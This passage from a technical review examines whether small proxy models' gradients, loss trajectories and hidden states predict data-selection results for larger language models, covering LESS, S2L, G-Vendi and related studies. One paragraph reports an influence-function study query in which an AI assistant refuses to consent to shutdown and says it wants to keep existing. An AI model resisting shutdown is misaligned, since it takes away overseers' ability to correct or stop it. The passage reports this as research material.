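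They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They computed each example's gradient on only the answer tokens and left out the parameters that represent individual vocabulary items, so that shared answer words alone could not make two gradients similar. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all 4,096 pairs of examples.

Individual gradients are noisy, and noisier datasets have lower average similarities. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average similarity between examples in dataset A and examples in dataset B by √(c_A c_B), where c is the average similarity between examples within one dataset. If each gradient is a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise, the result estimates the cosine between the two common directions.

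Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but formats from different classes had a similarity of about 0, no higher than for datasets with neither in common. This ordering held in models from four families with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early in pretraining to the finished chat models.

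Kim and colleagues then looked at the data that LESS had selected for three benchmarks, none of which had any examples in the pool. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common, and for TyDi QA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. This weakens the claim that LESS finds examples of the right reasoning skill. It is not evidence that LESS fails, because data in the right format may well raise benchmark scores, as they acknowledge.

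Two models may have similar gradient tables merely because both tables reflect format, which would make a small model look like a better proxy than it is. As a rough illustration, suppose each model gives a similarity of 0.4 to any two datasets in the same format class and 0 to any others, plus variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 that is unrelated to the other model's. Across the 595 pairs of datasets in this design, the two models' similarities would have a correlation of about 0.8, but among pairs within a single format class, the correlation would be 0. A developer who saw only the overall correlation would conclude that the proxy was excellent, even though it would be useless for finding redundancy among multiple-choice questions.

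Kim and colleagues did not correlate one model's table with another's, so this is only a possibility. Format would also explain less of the variation between individual examples than between whole datasets. If the average similarity within each dataset were 0.1, a corrected value of 0.4 would correspond to a raw average of only 0.04. Most of any one example's gradient would then come from something other than format, which could determine which examples are nearest neighbours.

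The result does not show that content is irrelevant to redundancy, for two more reasons. First, at most 64 of the 4,096 example pairs behind each average match a question with itself in another format. The near-zero similarity therefore shows that different arithmetic problems have little in common when their formats differ, not whether the same problem in two formats is redundant. Second, the answers are very short, often a single letter or word, so content can have little effect on the gradient. Kim and colleagues classify about two-thirds of the LESS pool as longer free-form responses, but they did not run the controlled experiment on such data.

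A comparison of proxy and target gradients should therefore at least use examples that share a format. If the two models still agree on which worked solutions are similar, differences in format can't explain the agreement.

### Influence in small and large models

An older line of research does suggest that gradients change in character as models grow. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated which pretraining texts most affected a model's response to a given prompt. An influence function approximates the effect of adding a training text z on the loss for a query z′. Up to sign, it is

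g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. Without H⁻¹ in the middle, this would be the dot product of the two gradients. The extra factor gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Computing it exactly is hopeless for a large model, and the main technical contribution of Grosse and colleagues was an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

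One query is a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One of them, a news report on Israeli coalition politics, contains the phrase "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the query but had a related theme. The first is a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second describes a man close to death in a desert.

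A proxy like the smaller model would treat two texts as similar because they share a phrase, while a target like the larger model would do so because they share an idea. Kazdan and colleagues' later finding that translations become effective duplicates only for stronger models is consistent with this. But this part of Grosse and colleagues' evidence is qualitative, since it comes from people reading the top-ranked examples for a modest number of queries. Grosse and colleagues could also search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they studied pretrained models rather than fine-tuning.

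This finding is also in some tension with the results of Kim and colleagues, who saw format dominate at every size they tried. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters, so format might stop dominating in larger models. It is at least as likely that the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues point out that influence studies relate pretraining documents to what a model writes, whereas data selection compares fine-tuning examples with each other. The curvature correction may also matter, because it can shrink a direction that many examples share, and a common answer format could plausibly be one.

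Later work on influence does not fully fit the idea of a steady shift from shared words to shared ideas as models grow. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compares influence rankings with BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, in six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The two agree to some extent at the top of the rankings, which fits what Grosse and colleagues saw in their smaller model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranks 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 100 queries, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported the answer to a factual question reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. So even in fairly large models, obviously relevant documents are often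 not among the most influential.

The most careful test is by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They compared the two to confirm that the first model had learned the property from those sentences, then checked whether influence methods picked the sentences out. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but not all of them had the property. How many did, and how the others were related, varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. The models were all small GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so Grosse and colleagues' contrast between models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters still lacks a controlled replication.

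Khaddaj and colleagues come closest to comparing gradients numerically across model sizes, though mainly for images. They used the gradients of image classifiers of different widths to estimate how much each training image helps or hurts a prediction. They then tested how well these estimates predicted the largest network's losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with the largest network's own gradients and at least 0.19 with those of networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful and most harmful images for a given prediction also overlapped heavily between sizes.

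Near-equal accuracy is encouraging, but it does not mean that the estimates themselves are nearly equal. Two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth can have any correlation with each other from about −0.92 to 1. Khaddaj and colleagues compared scores between model sizes directly, including for language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters. For those models, each score describes how much a training text helps on a whole benchmark, so it measures relevance, and two texts with the same score could have nothing else in common.

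As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed gradient similarities among the same fine-tuning examples in a small and a large language model and correlated the two matrices. This is surprising, because the measurement takes little compute. At the rate LESS collected gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples would take about 20 minutes on one A100 and provide almost 2 million pairs. Until someone does this, the case that pairwise gradient similarities transfer between models rests on analogy with hidden states, influence scores and image classifiers.

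### Loss trajectories

S2L depends on the premise that examples whose losses rise and fall together as a small model trains also do so on a large one. Yang and colleagues take this premise from *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022). That study uses saved checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer.

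Xia and colleagues tracked the perplexity of about 100,000 tokens in passages from books. For each model, they fitted a line to each token's perplexity over the later checkpoints and classed the token as still improving, getting worse or levelled off. Tokens that had levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also levelled off in larger models, but tokens that had levelled off in the largest model were often still improving in smaller ones. When they plotted the perplexity of a group of tokens against the model's overall perplexity instead of training time, the curves for different model sizes largely coincided.

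This partly supports S2L. If a large model goes through the same stages as a small one, only faster, then two examples with the same trajectory on the small model should also have matching trajectories on the large one. This would not require the two models' losses on each example to be close at every checkpoint, although S2L's theorem assumes that they are. But the large model also reaches later stages that the small model never does, and the small model's trajectories hold no information about those stages.

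Xia and colleagues generated texts by favouring words to which a 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as a sentence that begins with "Fortunately" and then says the day wasn't all that great. The smallest model's perplexity on these texts fell throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's fell at first and then rose. A small proxy could therefore group such texts with ordinary prose even though a larger target model would treat the two quite differently.

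The study by Xia and colleagues also supports S2L less broadly than Yang and colleagues suggest. It covers tokens in pretraining, not whole examples in fine-tuning, and the matching curves are averages over groups of tokens. The three categories covered only about 60% of tokens, and the rest did not follow consistent trends across model sizes. Yang and colleagues write that the consistency extends to different model families. The evidence is that fully trained models from another family, GPT-Neo, ranked in the same order by size on the generated texts. Xia and colleagues limit their conclusions to models trained on the same data in similar ways.

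Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They plot clusters from Pythia-70M that stayed together on a Pythia model 40 times its size. This is the only direct check of the premise in the setting where S2L uses it, but the plot only illustrates the point and doesn't measure it. A stronger test would cluster the examples separately on each model and compare the number of pairs that stay together with the number expected by chance.

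For their second piece of evidence, they formed 100 clusters from Pythia-70M's loss trajectories and calculated the share of each cluster that belonged to its most common topic. They did the same with clusters based on the hidden states of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Most of the trajectory clusters consisted mainly of one topic, and they separated topics better than the Phi-2 clusters did.

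That result is impressive for such a small model, but it compares each clustering with topic labels rather than with the other clustering. For example, if the proxy groups algebra problems 1 and 2 together and 3 and 4 together, while the target pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, both clusterings are perfectly pure but have no pair in common. Yang and colleagues treat Phi-2's hidden states as the ground truth for similarity, and by that standard a clustering that differs from Phi-2's should count against the proxy. They also recommend clustering each source of a mixed dataset separately. If they did so here, some of the purity may reflect which source each problem came from.

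Format may also play a part here. The clusters that Yang and colleagues describe include one of open-ended algebra questions, one of long texts that call for a program as the answer, and one of multiple-choice questions. A model's loss on a single-letter answer behaves differently from its loss on a page of code, whatever the mathematics involved, so these clusters could come out much the same on any two models. A harder test is whether a proxy and a target would group a thousand algebra problems the same way when all the problems share a format.

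## Diversity scores from a small model as predictors of a larger model's performance

Another way to test a proxy is to score many datasets with it, train a model on each, and see whether the higher-scoring datasets produce better models. Jung and colleagues ran the largest such test for gradient diversity, using G-Vendi scores from a half-billion-parameter model. But nearly all the models they trained were about as small as the proxy, so only a little of their evidence concerns larger models.

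### How G-Vendi works

The proxy is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, which Jung and colleagues used as downloaded, without further training. Given a dataset of prompts with responses, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the proxy's loss on the response, given the prompt.
2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that every example counts equally.
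3. Reduce it to 1,024 numbers by random projection.
4. Compute the Vendi score of the projected gradients, which is the exponential of the entropy of their similarity matrix.

The reasoning, like that behind LESS, starts from the fact that a training example helps with a test example to the extent that their gradients align. LESS needs examples of the target task. Jung and colleagues argue that if the developer doesn't know the task, training gradients that point in many directions are more likely to include some that help. They also skip LESS's warm-up training. They accept that warm-up may give better estimates of how much one example helps another, but expect a model without it to be good enough for judging how much the training examples vary.

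The score rises with the number of examples. In one experiment, samples of 10,000 examples scored about 63, and samples of 50,000 from the same source scored about 104. Scores can therefore be compared only between datasets of the same size.

### The main correlation

To keep quality roughly constant, Jung and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write all the data. It produced 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then drew 180 mathematics subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples each, and 120 inference subsets of 10,000 or 50,000.

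Random subsets of a large pool all have nearly the same diversity, so the researchers had to build subsets that differed. For high diversity, they clustered the pool and sampled evenly across clusters. For low diversity, they started from a few examples and kept adding similar ones. They also mixed subsets of different kinds. They did this once with gradients and once with embeddings, which are vectors from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

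They trained Llama-3.2-1B on each mathematics subset and DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, on each inference subset. They measured performance as a model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same model trained on the entire pool, averaged over seven benchmarks that had not supplied the pool's seed examples. The table gives Spearman correlations between each diversity measure and performance. The last column gives the correlations for the test sets of the two mathematics collections that did supply the seeds.

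| Measure | Mathematics, unseen benchmarks | Inference, unseen benchmarks | Mathematics, familiar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Entropy of the skills each problem needs | 0.812 | – | 0.695 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
| Average embedding dissimilarity | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | −0.341 |

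The embeddings came from a model 14 times the size of the G-Vendi proxy, so the choice of feature seems to have mattered more than the size of the model used to measure diversity. Each figure probably rests on about 60 subsets, if the subsets were split equally across sizes. With that many, G-Vendi's lead over embeddings looks real for mathematics, but its smaller lead on inference tasks could be chance. At least one benchmark, GSM-IC, is only loosely "unseen", because it consists of problems from one of the seed collections with irrelevant sentences added.

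On the unseen benchmarks, a diverse subset of 10,000 examples often did better than a less diverse one of 100,000. On the familiar benchmarks, subset size mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt performance there, but above a certain level, more diversity did not reliably help.

The correlation depends on how widely the subsets vary in diversity, and Jung and colleagues made them vary a lot. If the correlation is 0.9 over the full range, it falls to about 0.57 among candidates whose scores vary only a third as much, assuming the same scatter around the trend. G-Vendi could therefore be excellent for detecting a badly repetitive dataset but mediocre for choosing between two reasonable ones.

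These correlations also provide very little evidence about the effect of a size gap, because Llama-3.2-1B is only two to three times the proxy's size and DeBERTa-v3-large is slightly smaller than the proxy.

### Changing the proxy

Jung and colleagues next recomputed G-Vendi on the mathematics subsets of 10,000 examples with two other proxies.

| Proxy | Correlation with the original proxy's scores | Correlation with performance |
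|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (original) | 1 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (base model) | 0.811 | 0.772 |

Two models from different developers, one at least twice the size of the other, ranked the datasets in much the same order. This is the best available evidence that gradient-based diversity rankings transfer between models. It also removes the worry that the main result might hold only because the proxy and the larger model that wrote the data are both Qwen models. But 1 billion parameters is still small, and agreement at that size doesn't imply agreement at 8 or 70 billion.

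The base model did worst, although it differs from the original proxy only in lacking instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a proxy, instruction tuning apparently matters more than a doubling in size or a change of developer. Jung and colleagues suggest that the Llama proxy did slightly better than the original because it derives from the same base model as the student they trained. That is plausible, but the difference between 0.909 and 0.898 is far too small to show it. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison with a Qwen student, since the Qwen proxy should then do better if they are right.

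Gradient similarities can also change a great deal with the choice of layers. To save compute, Lee and colleagues tried using gradients from only the last few layers, and correlated the resulting similarities with full-gradient similarities on 100 examples. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the last three layers gave a correlation of 0.92, but the last two gave only 0.26. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the last two gave 0.93. A developer who reuses one proxy model's choice of layers for another could therefore lose most of the information in the full gradient without noticing.

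### Changing the student

In a short experiment, Jung and colleagues directly tested whether the small proxy's scores predict a larger model's performance by keeping the proxy and changing the student. They picked five of the 10,000-example mathematics subsets at random and trained three models on each. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, is 16 times the size of the proxy. Subsets with higher G-Vendi scores consistently gave better results on the unseen benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy differed by up to 25.4% between subsets.

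Five datasets are enough to suggest a relationship between the scores and performance, but too few to show how strong it is. If the two were unrelated, the scores would put all five datasets in the right order by chance once in 120 tries. But even if the correlation among the five were 0.9, a standard 95% interval for the true value would run from about 0.1 to 0.99. Using three students adds little evidence, because all three trained on the same subsets. If the least diverse subset happened to contain more wrong solutions, for example, all three would do badly on it.

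The 25.4% difference is between extremes, so it shows that diversity can matter a lot to an 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show that the proxy can rank similar datasets correctly. Jung and colleagues also did not report how embedding diversity ordered the same five subsets. Embedding diversity had a correlation of about 0.75 with performance overall, so it might well have put them in nearly the same order.

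Jung and colleagues also did not compute G-Vendi with Llama-3.1-8B's own gradients, so the experiment lacks the most direct test of transfer, a comparison of the proxy's scores with the target's own. Good predictions from the proxy can't replace this comparison. If the proxy's scores and the target's own scores each had a correlation of 0.9 with performance over a large set of datasets, their correlation with each other could still be as low as 0.62. The target's own scores might also predict performance much better than the proxy's, in which case a developer would lose accuracy by using the proxy, or no better, in which case the proxy would save computation without losing accuracy. No published study appears to have made this comparison with gradients.

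### Reasoning, or the wording of solutions

Jung and colleagues think G-Vendi works because gradients reflect how a problem is solved rather than what it is about. To test this, they prompted a model with example problems and personas (short descriptions of imagined people) to generate two datasets of 100,000 math problems each. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas. DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so it covers many topics but few kinds of reasoning.

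| Samples of 10,000 problems | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on unseen benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

G-Vendi ranked the better dataset first, and the embedding score ranked it second. With samples of 50,000, the performance gap between the datasets was larger, and G-Vendi still ranked them correctly. The embedding scores were 30.8 and 31.2, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated samples. The embedding score was therefore uninformative at that size rather than clearly wrong.

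This is good evidence that G-Vendi detects something useful that embeddings miss, but it is less clear whether it detects reasoning. Jung and colleagues show three example problems, each with its nearest neighbours by embedding and by gradient. For a problem about children's Pokémon cards, the nearest problem by embedding is also about Pokémon cards, while the nearest by gradient is about lemons but has the same arithmetic structure. In all three examples, though, the solution to the nearest problem by gradient also opens in almost the same words as the original solution. Similarly, every inference example in their published clusters has the same answer, "entailment".

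These are a few hand-picked cases, but they fit the finding that answer format can dominate gradients. When one model writes all the solutions, it tends to use the same phrases for the same method, so wording and method vary together, and a score that responds to either will predict performance. In data from several sources, wording could vary even when the method doesn't, and a dataset might score well only because its writers have different habits. Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi to compare datasets from different sources, because the strong correlation appears only when quality is carefully controlled.

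If G-Vendi mostly measures whether solutions share a template, its rankings should carry over easily to larger models, because models of any size can detect a shared template. But the rankings would then be least informative for a strong target model that has already learned the templates and differs from the proxy in what it still has to learn.

### Generating data with the proxy

Prismatic Synthesis, the method that gives Jung and colleagues' paper its title, uses the proxy's gradients to decide which new examples to keep. It repeats three steps:

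1. Cluster the existing examples by their gradients, with one cluster for every hundred examples.
2. Show a large language model five random examples from the pool and have it write new ones.
3. Compute the new examples' gradients and keep only those that fall in the smaller half of the clusters.

Each round therefore adds the kinds of examples that are rarest in the pool. For mathematics, Jung and colleagues started from 94,000 existing problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote new problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, wrote three solutions to each. The researchers kept a problem only if at least two of its solutions had the same answer, and they removed anything that resembled a test question. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the million problems that remained.

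The resulting model, PrismMath-7B, averaged 75.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.1 before fine-tuning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its 671-billion-parameter R1, averaged 72.8. PrismMath's result is impressive because its training solutions came from a much smaller model and no human checked them. But the comparison is weak evidence about the proxy, because the two models trained on different problems and solutions, with different filtering, and any of these differences could explain a gap of 2.5 points.

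In a smaller experiment that isolates the method better, Jung and colleagues compared Prismatic Synthesis with plain and persona-guided generation, again training a 7-billion-parameter model, on datasets of up to 100,000 examples. Persona-guided generation gave the best results below 5,000 examples. Between 50,000 and 100,000, Prismatic Synthesis kept improving while the other two methods levelled off.

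So a half-billion-parameter proxy can improve the training data of a model 14 times its size, compared with not filtering for diversity. But Jung and colleagues did not run the same loop with a different measure in the third step. Clustering by embeddings, or by the 7-billion-parameter model's own gradients, might have done as well or better. Keeping only examples from sparse clusters may also favour harder or less common problems, which could help for reasons other than diversity. The inference dataset they made in the same way is not evidence about larger models, because they tested it on DeBERTa-v3-large.

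### When higher scores stop helping

Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, dispute the main correlation. They point out that Jung and colleagues tested only part of the range of Vendi scores, because they never searched for the subsets with the highest possible scores. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for the extremes. Maximising the score is normally very slow because it requires recomputing the eigenvalues for each candidate example. Bilmes and colleagues found a way to update the existing eigenvalues instead, which made the search about 35,000 times faster.

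Researchers built subsets of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, with gradient Vendi scores from very low to very high, and trained a small image classifier on each for the same number of steps. Accuracy rose with the score over the lower part of the range but fell as the score rose at the top. Overall, the score correlated poorly with accuracy, even among subsets of the same size with equal numbers of images per category.

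Another measure, facility location, predicted accuracy well from the same gradients. It takes the similarity between each example in the full pool and the closest selected example, and adds these up. A subset therefore scores high on facility location if it represents the pool, but high on the Vendi score if it is spread out, which probably explains why the two differed in how well they predicted accuracy. The most spread-out subset of a large pool will contain many oddities, such as mislabelled or unrecognisable images, which are unlike everything else but not useful.

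This result comes mainly from image classification, using gradients from only the network's last layer, and it doesn't refute the correlation Jung and colleagues found within the range they studied. But it suggests caution about maximising diversity as measured by a proxy, rather than only measuring it. The risk is probably greater with a small proxy, because the search will also favour examples that look distinctive only because the proxy handles them badly.

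Lee and colleagues maximised G-Vendi on text and found a small benefit. Their selection raised the average G-Vendi score of a training batch from 315 to 520 on DCLM, a filtered web corpus. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the selected data and compared it with one trained on a random selection. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 52.9 on DCLM, and from 45.1 to 45.6 on FineWeb, a less filtered corpus. Individual benchmarks moved much more, in both directions. On FineWeb, one rose by 6.9 points and another fell by 6.6, so an average gain of half a point may be noise.

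Lee and colleagues did better by trading some diversity for quality, as judged by a separate classifier. On DCLM, this combination had a batch score of only about 425, but the benchmark average rose to 54.0, against 53.0 when they selected for quality alone. The data with the highest G-Vendi score therefore did not produce the best model. Document length may also explain part of the effect. On DCLM, the documents chosen for gradient diversity averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,230 for random ones.

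### Other diversity measures and larger students

The strongest evidence from larger student models comes from hidden states. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind S2L, compared 11 existing diversity measures. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 conversations each from one pool, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset, and scored the resulting models on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges the answers. They repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B on 25 datasets. For each measure, they averaged its Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance.

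A version of the Vendi score, computed on hidden states, had a correlation of 0.78 with performance for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. Facility location, the best measure in Bilmes and colleagues' experiments, had correlations of 0.77 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Measures of vocabulary had slightly negative correlations for both. NovelSum, a new measure that Yang, Nan and colleagues propose, had the highest correlations, 0.97 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. It adds up each example's distances to the others, giving most weight to its nearest neighbours and increasing distances in dense regions such as mathematics and code.

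The figure of 0.97 is probably optimistic. Some datasets consisted of a few examples repeated many times, in one case a single example repeated 10,000 times, and almost any sensible measure would rank those last. The correlations also depend on NovelSum's settings, and doubling the one that controls the stretching lowered them to 0.76 and 0.37.

Yang, Nan and colleagues also compared NovelSum computed with hidden states from the model they were fine-tuning to NovelSum computed with those from other models. This comparison is missing for G-Vendi. The table gives each version's correlation with the fine-tuned model's performance.

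| Fine-tuned model | With its own hidden states | With those of the other fine-tuned model | With those of Llama-2-7B | With those of BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Each target's own hidden states predicted its performance best. Hidden states from another model of about the same size predicted it less well, by 0.03 to 0.09. With BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, the drop was 0.07 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. BERT is also a much older model and an encoder, so its size may not be the reason. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model would have been a fairer test of a small proxy.

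Even so, these results are more encouraging than the direct comparisons of hidden states. NovelSum depends heavily on near neighbours (without the extra weight on them, its correlation for Llama fell to 0.55), and different models agree least about near neighbours. Yet swapping one large language model for another did little to weaken the correlation. This is likely because a dataset's score averages over thousands of examples, so many disagreements about individual neighbours cancel out. If so, a proxy could be reliable enough to choose between datasets but not to decide which of two similar examples to delete.

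Two other studies from 2026 are relevant to the uses of gradient diversity, though neither uses a small model as a proxy for a larger one. Jiao and Xiong measured how much gradients vary within a group of examples, using the model they were training. This variation correlated at about 0.6 with the error from estimating the group's effect as the average of its members' individual effects. A Vendi score computed without gradients reached at most 0.48. The result supports the view that gradients contain information that other features lack, but it concerns when individual scores are misleading, not which groups are best. Su and colleagues tested measures on datasets whose diversity they had set themselves, without training any models. Graph Entropy, which first links the examples into a graph, did best overall. The best measure therefore depends on the data, the features and the test, and there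 is not yet a good reason to expect G-Vendi's correlation of 0.9 to hold generally.

The student swap would be a much stronger test with 60 of Jung and colleagues' subsets instead of five. Yang, Nan and colleagues took about an hour to fine-tune a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, using a machine with four or eight data-centre chips. At that rate, training Llama-3.1-8B on 60 subsets would take less than three days.

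## Choosing data with a small model's clusters and training a larger one

A developer can choose diverse training data for a larger model without a diversity score, by grouping the examples with a small model and taking some from every group. S2L groups the examples by their loss trajectories, and other methods group them by their hidden states.

A full test of whether data selection transfers from a small model to a larger one requires training the larger model on data selected with the small model, on data selected with the larger model by the same method, and on random data of the same size. Few experiments with language models include all three.

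### How S2L selects examples

Yang and colleagues tested S2L mainly on MathInstruct, the pool of 262,040 mathematics problems, which combines 13 existing datasets. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Pythia-70M on the pool and record its loss on every example every 500 training steps.
2. Divide each source dataset into 100 clusters by loss trajectory, using the standard k-means algorithm.
3. Sort the clusters from smallest to largest.
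4. Visit the clusters in that order. The quota for each is the number of examples still to be chosen, divided by the number of clusters still to visit. Take the whole cluster if it is no larger than the quota, and otherwise take a random sample of that size.

Suppose the budget is 30 examples and the clusters contain 4, 10 and 86. The first quota is 10, so S2L takes all 4 examples in the smallest cluster. That leaves 26 examples for two clusters, so the next quota is 13 and S2L takes all 10. The last 16 come from the largest cluster. S2L therefore keeps every example in the small clusters but only 19% of the large one, while random selection would keep about 30% of each.

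S2L never compares examples within a cluster, so if a small cluster consists of ten copies of one problem, all ten may go into the training set. But this also means the proxy only has to get the broad groups right. That is an advantage, because models seem to agree more about broad groups than about which individual examples are most similar.

S2L also takes little compute. Training the proxy for three passes over MathInstruct in batches of 128 takes about 6,100 steps, during which each example's loss is recorded 12 times. If each recording requires a forward pass over the whole pool, standard estimates imply that recording the losses takes more compute than training the proxy. Together, the two take about 2% of the compute needed to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the full pool.

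### Results on mathematics problems

In their first set of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained every model for as many steps as three passes over the full pool would take, so a model trained on only 30,000 examples saw each one about 26 times. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

Pythia-410M, the target model, averaged higher when trained on 30,000 examples chosen by S2L, or 11% of the pool, than on the full pool. None of the other published methods beat random selection with 30,000 examples. S2L led the next-best method by 4.7 points with 30,000 examples, 4.6 with 50,000 and 2.4 with 100,000. These margins are large for a model that solves so few problems. With 50,000 examples, for instance, the best version of facility location averaged only 10.5%. But the target is only six times the size of the proxy and belongs to the same family.

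Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, is a harder test because it is nearly 40 times the size of Pythia-70M and comes from a different family. The table shows its average accuracy after training on 50,000 examples chosen in different ways.

| Training data for Phi-2 | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 38.5 |
| Examples whose loss falls most in fine-tuning | 48.7 |
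| Examples of middling perplexity | 52.5 |
| Random examples | 54.1 |
| Examples the selecting model is least confident about | 54.3 |
| Facility location on hidden states | 54.5 |
| S2L | 57.3 |
| All 262,040 examples | 57.7 |

S2L beat random selection on all six benchmarks and came within half a point of training on the full pool. Its 3.2-point lead over random selection is unlikely to be luck with the test questions. The benchmarks have between 514 and 5,000 questions each, so the standard error of the lead is roughly 0.9 points. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the table gives one result per method and no spread across repeated runs.

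Yang and colleagues also used a proxy for the rival methods in this table, computing the features with Pythia-410M instead of Phi-2. The table is therefore good evidence that a 70-million-parameter model's loss trajectories can be more useful than a 410-million-parameter model's hidden states, but we can't judge from it how either compares with features from Phi-2 itself.

The second set of experiments used half the pool and the same number of passes as full training, which halves the training time. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 65.4 when trained on S2L's half and 65.2 when trained on the full pool. Llama-2-7B, which is 100 times the proxy's size, averaged 48.2 when trained on S2L's half, against 50.4 for the full pool.

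All of Llama's shortfall comes from SimulEq, a set of word problems that require simultaneous equations. Its accuracy there was 31.9 with S2L's half of the data and 50.2 with the full pool. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 51.5 with S2L's half and 50.5 with the full pool. The proxy's clusters may not have separated simultaneous equations from other problems, leaving too few of them in the selection. Phi-3-mini is some evidence against this, since its SimulEq score hardly changed (51.6 against 51.9). But before any fine-tuning, Phi-3-mini scored 34.8 on SimulEq and Llama scored 2.3, so Llama probably had more to learn from any missing examples.

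The two Llama results may also not be comparable. Yang and colleagues cite the full-data figures from the paper that introduced MathInstruct, so a different team trained the full-data model. Differences in training or scoring could partly explain the gap of 18 points on one benchmark and about one point in the other direction on the rest.

Neither half-data experiment includes a random half for comparison. With the same number of training steps, Phi-2 scored only 3.6 points lower when trained on a random fifth of the pool than on the whole pool. A random half might well have matched the full pool on Phi-3-mini too. The experiment with the largest size gap therefore provides the least evidence about S2L.

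### A clinical test and other proxies

Yang and colleagues also tried S2L on radiology reports from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The task was to briefly summarize a scan's detailed findings for clinicians. The target model was Pythia-1B, about 14 times the size of the proxy, and the pool had 61,500 examples.

Training the model on 30,000 examples chosen by S2L matched full-data training on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference summary. It did better than full-data training on ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared sequence, and on BERTScore, which compares meanings. Training on 30,000 random examples did worse than full-data training on all three. This comparison with random selection suggests that S2L's benefit isn't limited to mathematics, but none of the three scores measures whether a summary is medically correct.

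Another experiment compared two other proxies, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 (a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI), by training Pythia-410M on the data selected with each. The results were comparable, even though GPT-2 and the Pythia models have different developers and pretraining data.

The proxies may have produced much the same clusters, which would be evidence of pairwise transfer. Or they may have produced different clusters that were equally useful, in which case the exact clusters don't matter much. Yang and colleagues could have checked this by counting how many pairs of examples the proxies put in the same cluster, but they compared only the accuracy of the trained models.

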